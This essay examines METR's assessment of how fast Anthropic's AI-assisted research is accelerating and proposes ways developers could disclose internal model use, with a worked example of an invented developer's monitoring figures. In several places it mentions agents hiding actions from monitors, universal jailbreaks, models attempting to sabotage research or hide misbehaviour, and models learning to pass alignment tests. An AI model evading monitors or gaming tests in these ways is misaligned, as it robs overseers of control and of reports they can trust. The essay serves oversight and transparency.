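METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgement. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which software or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report that METR warned progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much. They also report some disagreement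 within METR's team.

### Why METR credited AI

METR considered several other causes. It was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply started increasing its training compute faster. Rodriguez said that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

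METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude led less than 1% of research as late as February 2026. But AI could still have helped a great deal by then without leading the work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than doing research alone.

METR's argument by elimination could be wrong if METR overlooked a cause or if several small causes add up. The 80% figure is a well-informed guess, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, so outside readers can't trace how METR arrived at it.

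The 80% also matters for the threshold, because research that is twice as fast as last year isn't necessarily twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it added 0.72, and the pace without that extra help would be 1.18. The extra help would therefore make research about 1.6 times as fast. But AI was already helping in the earlier period. If it made research 20% faster then, its total effect now would be a factor of about 1.9. If the pace had instead risen to 3, near the top of METR's range, AI would make research at least 2.1 times as fast. METR's figures therefore don't establish whether Anthropic had passed a factor of 2, and the answer depends partly on how much AI was helping before October 2025.

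### The twelvefold polls

In informal Slack polls and interviews cited in METR's assessment, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR found such reports "challenging to interpret". People who answer an informal poll may be the ones who use AI most, and their estimates have the same weaknesses as those in Anthropic's earlier staff surveys.

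The claim is very large if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests testing the earlier fourfold figure by asking whether the company would be equally happy if it lost all AI help but every technical employee could do four hours' work in one. That work includes meetings and thinking as well as coding. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain across the whole job would require AI to speed up at least 92% of it, even if AI did that part instantly.

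Even a true twelvefold gain in staff productivity wouldn't make research 12 times as fast. Anthropic and Greenblatt each estimated how the pace of progress depends on staff productivity. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's figures and 2.7 times as fast on Greenblatt's. The polls are therefore compatible with a doubling, as METR observed, but also with quite different results. The increase from sixfold to twelvefold suggests that staff found the newer model more useful, but it doesn't show how much more.

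METR was least sure about future progress. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it wasn't confident that it had found them all.

### What a reader can check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It left METR free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

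Readers can still check part of the case. They can test Anthropic's released models, refit the published index scores with different assumptions, as dprkay did, and compare the results with Anthropic's earlier claims. They can also see that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. If Anthropic releases Model 3 or 4, they can check whether that model's scores were roughly right.

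Outsiders have to trust METR on most of the rest, including the role of training compute, the share of the acceleration due to AI, and the absence of obvious bottlenecks. They also have to trust that the scores and records Anthropic gave METR were accurate. METR said that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Unless the evidence is disclosed, a sceptical researcher could challenge the index calculation but could hardly challenge the 80% figure.

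The redacted evidence may not have been decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Zvi takes METR to be implying that the public index figures are just the part of the argument it could publish, and that the full argument is stronger. That may be right, but METR's uncertainty is a reason not to treat the redacted evidence as proof.

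A report with few redactions isn't necessarily more transparent, because its reviewers may have had few secrets to reveal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under stricter terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But this was a fairly lightweight review based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the assessors who spent 11 weeks with internal data could have revealed far more secrets.

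### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the day METR published. He is also the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In his statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

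McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. This reason is more convincing for a training technique than for a rough estimate of AI's contribution, which METR was able to publish anyway. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

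He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, along with new safety and security measures. That analysis would be another self-report, but Anthropic could use it to give its full range of estimates and say plainly whether it thinks it has crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". It already looked to Ajeya Cotra of METR as if the company had, based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy.

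Zvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and he backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. When the August risk report came out, he had considered it a moderately positive sign "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's review shows that the public version made the company's own estimate sound more settled than it was, but not that Anthropic had hidden the worst.

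Even some specialists had low expectations based on the public evidence. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi. These people follow AI companies closely, so the fact that some of them changed their minds after seeing internal data suggests that it showed something the public evidence didn't. They could also have given too much weight to impressive internal data, which only someone who can read the redacted evidence could rule out.

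### One cooperative company

An outsider learned something important by reading the private version, even though Anthropic's public statement was defensible. The public statement left out a few words about uncertainty concerning a threshold that was supposed to trigger stronger precautions. We can't tell why. The writers may have wanted a simple sentence, or the company may have preferred not to say that it could already have crossed its own threshold. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors might have welcomed news of faster progress.

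Other developers may differ from Anthropic in either direction. Anthropic invited METR, gave it a lot of staff time and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. A company with more to hide would have more reason to refuse, so the gap between its public and private accounts could be much larger. But a company might also keep assessors out to protect its trade secrets while describing its progress accurately, and one that badly needed money might overstate how much AI was helping. METR had internal data only from Anthropic for this assessment, so its estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models doesn't show how OpenAI's or Google's public statements compare with their private ones.

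## How the evidence could be made stronger, and at what cost

Developers have four main reasons to keep details of internal use secret. The details could help rivals, speed up the race to build stronger models, help someone steal a model, or show attackers how to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions malicious use and commercial sensitivity, and gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects. Some of these reasons are good, so any proposal for stronger evidence has to address them.

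### When secrecy is justified

Sam McCandlish gave the fullest version of the argument about a race in a statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, defending the redactions in METR's November assessment. He accepted that the speed of AI progress matters to the public because it determines how quickly the risks grow. But he argued that if rivals learned exactly how Anthropic had sped up, they could go faster too, and the risks would grow faster still.

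Someone who didn't care about Anthropic's profits could accept this argument for redaction, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't separate the two motives. For any particular fact, though, they can ask whether a rival could use it, whether a summary would do as well, and whether officials could see it even if the public can't.

A rival could use a training technique directly, but could do very little with the date Anthropic's staff got a new model or the number of sessions a monitor halted. Zvi regrets that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That is a harder case, because the public needs the analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue, but a rival could use it to decide where to spend money next.

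The argument about a race also counts against what Anthropic did allow METR to publish. The news most likely to make rivals hurry is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, because it gives them a reason to go faster, even though it doesn't show them how as a technique would. If that news was worth publishing anyway, it should be easy to publish smaller facts that give rivals no reason to speed up and no help in doing so.

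Summaries work well when readers mainly need to know how serious something is. In their pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to Reuters. Another potential flaw might have let OpenAI's Codex agents act with all their users' permissions. Readers can understand why these flaws mattered without learning how to exploit them. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

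A summary is much less useful when experts could reasonably interpret the evidence in different ways. An economist who expects a bottleneck to slow Anthropic down soon can see which bottlenecks METR considered, but not why it found no convincing sign of them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a broader reason to publish evidence. She writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify. Researchers will struggle to develop standards if they can't examine assessors' judgements. A financial auditor can sum up a company's accounts in a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to prepare and check them. Without similar agreement on AI risk, readers would learn little from a one-line verdict on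 a company's control of its AI about what the assessor had established.

This is a strong argument for letting many researchers see the evidence eventually, but it doesn't require immediate publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a developer could tell regulators straight away how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. Trade secrets in AI lose value quickly, so a delay of six or twelve months might satisfy both developers and researchers in many cases.

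Developers have a weaker case for withholding information from officials than from the public. McCandlish's worry about rivals doesn't apply to a regulator that trains no models and has a legal duty of confidentiality. A legislature is less suited to keeping trade secrets, since more people would see them, but it could question executives in a closed session or ask a regulator whether a redacted passage supports the company's conclusion. Because officials can leak information or lose it to hackers, a developer could reasonably insist on showing them the most dangerous details, such as how to disable a monitor, only on its own premises.

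### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues weigh these costs for a list of specific questions about internal models. The table gives the main ones.

| Category | Example questions | Main cost of answering | What the public gets | What only regulators or trusted outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? How do they score on tests of AI research? What share of internal computing do they use? | Reveals research strategy and future models | Test scores and broad differences | Detailed computing figures |
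| Usage | What tasks do they do? How long do they work without human steering? What share of changes to the training pipeline does an expert review? | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | A general description | Specific pipelines and degrees of autonomy |
| Safeguards | What protections exist? How has the developer tried to defeat them? | Could help attackers or a misaligned model | A general description | Monitor designs and known weaknesses |
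| Governance | Which uses does the developer forbid? Who has access? What happens after worrying behaviour? | May expose weak procedures | A summary of the rules | Details of access and audits |

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between safeguards that shape a model's behaviour through training and those that catch violations. A developer can usually describe the training without revealing a weakness, but an attacker might learn something from how a monitor is configured. A company that refuses to discuss any of its safety measures is therefore withholding more than security requires.

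Sharing sensitive details with experts can improve safeguards. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. UK and US government testers with access to non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards for almost any request. The companies used these findings to strengthen their defences.

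Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they would start with four questions that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do internal models' abilities broadly differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

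The question about human review is the best of the four because its answer is a number that outsiders can track over time. Companies could easily answer the other three with paragraphs copied from one report to the next.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that a developer could cite its competitors' disclosures to argue that its own weak practices are no worse than normal. Unless someone has already set a minimum, publishing comparisons can therefore lower standards as well as raise them.

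### Measuring how much research AI does

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of automated AI research. These would track how much of the work AI does, how fast AI is improving, and the "oversight gap", meaning the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap if agents produce more code than people can check, or narrow it if AI gets good at checking code.

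The table shows seven of the measures, with Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Measure | What the developer records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | Models' scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI helps | High | Low |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, directing AI and checking its work | Moderate | Low to moderate |
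| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's controls catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | How often it has faults, for each level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by models to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Major decisions | AI's role in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |

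Developers already publish results for the two measures that are easiest to collect and least sensitive. The measures that best show whether people are still in control are harder to collect and more embarrassing to publish. If developers could choose freely from this list, the public would probably get more surveys and test scores but learn very little about oversight.

Other measures use ordinary business records, such as the number of researchers on each team, how a company divides its computing power, and computing's share of total research spending. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, spends $900 million on computing for research and $100 million on researchers. If computing spending rises to $1.9 billion and spending on researchers stays the same, computing's share rises from 90% to 95%. Larkfield might be replacing people with agents or training a larger model. Figures for how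 it divides its computing power would help distinguish the two.

The number of researchers is similarly ambiguous evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that human work may become more valuable just before full automation, because people still have to do whatever AI can't. A company could therefore be close to automating its research and still be hiring researchers.

Even a direct measure of oversight can be misread. Suppose Larkfield finds faults in 3% of the AI-written changes that experts reviewed and 1% of those that nobody reviewed. Larkfield probably sends its riskiest changes to experts, and people are more likely to find faults where they look, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that review made the code worse. To learn whether review works, Larkfield could randomly choose some low-risk changes for extra review and compare them with similar changes that didn't get it.

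*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a different objection, that it is unclear what value of a measure would show that automation had gone too far. Anthropic has reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee agents, but has not proposed levels at which these figures would trigger limits. Its safety policy does have a threshold for the overall pace of research. The paper also objects that oversight red-teaming, as Chan and colleagues describe it, mainly tests automated monitors, so a company could do well on it even if its staff no longer understood the research.

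This is a serious problem, but a measure can be useful even if developers don't know exactly what level is dangerous. Larkfield could promise to call in an outside reviewer if experts reviewed less than 60% of changes to its training code. If 60% were too high, the mistake would lead to an unnecessary investigation, which is much less disruptive than an unnecessary halt to research.

### One quarter at Larkfield

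Suppose Larkfield reports on its internal model use from April to June 2027 and gives different amounts of detail to the public, a regulator and an auditor.

| | Public version | Regulator's version | Auditor's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven in use on 30 June, four of them unreleased | Each model's abilities, permissions and start date | Access to the models |
| Use | 3 million agent sessions | Sessions for each model and type of task | All session logs |
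| Human review | Experts reviewed 70% of changes to the training code | Time spent on reviews, and faults found later | The changes and the reviewers' comments |
| Monitoring | Software halted 60 sessions | 52 of the 60 involved one unreleased model; in a test, the monitor caught 88 of 100 planted violations | The monitor's code and the sessions it let through |

A member of the public can work out that the monitor halted 20 sessions per million and compare this rate with the previous quarter's. They can also see that nearly a third of changes to the training code had no expert review, which would be a good thing for a journalist to ask about. They can't tell what the models were doing when the monitor stopped them, or how much the monitor missed.

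The regulator can see that one model accounted for most of the halted sessions. If that model ran 300,000 of the 3 million sessions, the monitor halted about 173 of its sessions per million, compared with three per million for all the other models. The regulator could ask Larkfield to restrict that model. Larkfield's test also makes the monitor appear effective, because a monitor that catches 88% of violations and has halted 60 sessions should have missed only about eight.

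The auditor reads 3,000 random sessions that the monitor let through and finds violations in three. That suggests about 3,000 missed violations among the 3 million sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 600 to 8,800. Even if the monitor missed only 600, it caught only about one violation in eleven. The test result was accurate but misleading, because Larkfield had planted the kinds of violation that it designed the monitor to catch.

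None of Larkfield's figures was false, but the regulator still reached the wrong conclusion about the monitor. The auditor could correct this publicly in one sentence, by stating that the monitor missed most violations, without describing any of them. It would be reasonable for Larkfield to want a few weeks to improve the monitor first, but much less reasonable for it to remove the sentence from the auditor's report.

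### Making a disclosure harder to slant

Larkfield could still slant the public version if it decided each quarter what to count. To prevent this, it should choose its measures before it knows the results. Sometimes it will have to replace one, for example when its models reach the maximum score on a test. It could then report the old and new measures together for two quarters, so that readers can see whether the change made its results look better.

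Reporting on fixed dates stops a company from waiting for a convenient moment to disclose its internal model use. Charnock and colleagues consider putting this information in a section of each system card or in a separate report published every few months. They prefer regular reports because a system card, though less work, would tend to cover only the use that contributed to the released model, and there would be no new card if the company released nothing.

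A regular report can still be out of date when it appears. Anthropic's August risk report describes the situation on 15 July, and Zvi notes that such reports can cover events up to a month earlier. A short update on any model that staff have started using since the cut-off date would fix most of this problem.

Selective examples are easier to interpret when the developer also publishes totals. A list of halted sessions means more when readers know how many sessions there were, just as OpenAI's proofs meant more once readers knew that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The total has to include failures, cancelled runs and work by models that the company has since withdrawn.

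Reports that nothing has changed make silence easier to interpret. If Larkfield has to make a statement every quarter, a missing one is a clear warning. Charnock and colleagues support a proposal to match a report's length to how much the risk has changed, so a report for a quarter with little change might be a page long. They would still require a company to report any new use of AI in sensitive work, even if the company thinks its previous safety argument covers that use.

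All of this depends on Larkfield's figures being right, so someone has to check them against a random sample of the logs. If 1% of the logs don't match the figures, an auditor who reads 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If only one log in 100,000 doesn't match, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 for the same chance. Random checks can therefore catch routine misreporting with little reading, but they are unlikely to find a single hidden disaster unless the sample is very large. The auditor also has to draw the sample from a complete list of logs, because a company that supplies the sample can leave out the worst sessions.

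### What makes an outside check credible

An outside assessor needs access to both unreleased models and records of how staff use them. Larkfield's auditor could have used the model alone to repeat the test with planted violations, but needed the logs to find out how many real violations the monitor had missed.

Readers also need to know what the assessor couldn't see or publish. Reuters reports that on 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. thezvi quotes Apollo Research's promise that its reports on OpenAI will list the questions it couldn't assess. Such a list is useful because readers tend to assume that an assessor found no problem with any subject it doesn't mention.

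Assessors can also judge a report's redactions. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a sabotage risk report, and METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. When Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed its redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers still couldn't see the missing text, but they had a second opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to remove it. This review adds little to a developer's burden, since the assessor has already read the original.

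Assessors could prevent silent withdrawal by publishing a list of participating companies before they start. If a company left, everyone would know, although not necessarily why. Some companies might not join under this rule, but outsiders would still learn more from a known refusal than from a withdrawal they never heard about.

Financial independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic believes that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators can also depend on the company for money and access. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic during the review.

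Someone other than the company's managers could choose the assessor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to Zvi, the Trust had not done so for the August report. A regulator could go further by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning assessors itself. An assessor who criticised Larkfield would then have much less reason to worry about losing future work there.

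"Audit" can describe very different amounts of checking, and published assurance levels would help readers tell them apart. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and others that Charnock and colleagues cite, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Anthropic's three tiers for evaluators describe what an evaluator may see and publish. They can't substitute for assurance levels because an evaluator with excellent access could still do a quick review, which would leave its conclusions less certain.

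### Objections

The first burden is staff time. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how much, but they expect most of the work to come at the beginning, when a company has to inventory its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse test results and the confidential summaries that state laws already require. The inventory would also be useful apart from reporting, since OpenAI missed a version of the model it was trying to shut down in July.

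Qualified assessors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. METR's assessment of Anthropic occupied about two and a half full-time people, so doing the same work continuously at five companies would take 12 or 13. Giving each company an embedded team of six would take 30. These are small numbers for an industry of this size, but each person needs to understand frontier research, and the companies that most need assessing can offer them much higher salaries.

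In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that employee-level access would give a small team so many documents that it would spend most of its time keeping up. Based on his experience with security audits, he expects real findings in the areas auditors have time to reach, but no reliable assurance about the rest.

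Krell is right that a small team can't read everything, but a random sample can be enough. Larkfield's auditor read one session in 1,000 and learned that the monitor was failing. Random sampling works much less well for studying how a company makes decisions or finding a flaw in one obscure system. For those tasks, it makes sense to follow Krell's suggestion that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable.

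Companies may also learn to satisfy a measure without improving what it measures. Chan and colleagues warn that "human review" could mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, so Larkfield could raise its figure from 70% to 100% by telling engineers to approve changes faster. Models' test results have a similar weakness because, as Cotra notes, it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on alignment tests. An assessor can partly deal with this by keeping some tests secret and changing them regularly, but this makes results harder to compare over time.

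A company could also avoid bad results by not looking for them. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. The best remedy is to require developers to examine their practices as well as report on them. If every large developer has to test its monitor each quarter, none can gain by staying ignorant. Confidential reviews can help too, because a company may be more open with an assessor who won't publish every embarrassing detail, but they leave the public with less evidence.

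Giving outsiders secrets also creates more places to steal them from. In May 2026, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, but METR (2026) considered this and an earlier key theft near misses, and increased its security spending. In the OpenAI pilot, the two evaluators worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. These precautions are probably reasonable for work on monitoring systems, provided the escort doesn't sit in on staff interviews.

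False reassurance is the hardest drawback to measure. Charnock and colleagues worry that companies might treat a list of recommended disclosures as a maximum rather than a minimum. Readers may also give an old assessment too much weight. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring as it existed up to 21 July but published their summary on 22 October. OpenAI was expanding the system during those tests, so by October it may have been better than the summary suggested or had new flaws. Assessors could give each conclusion an expiry date, or name the changes that would make it invalid, such as a new model or wider permissions. A company would then have to give the assessors access again to keep citing a favourable assessment.
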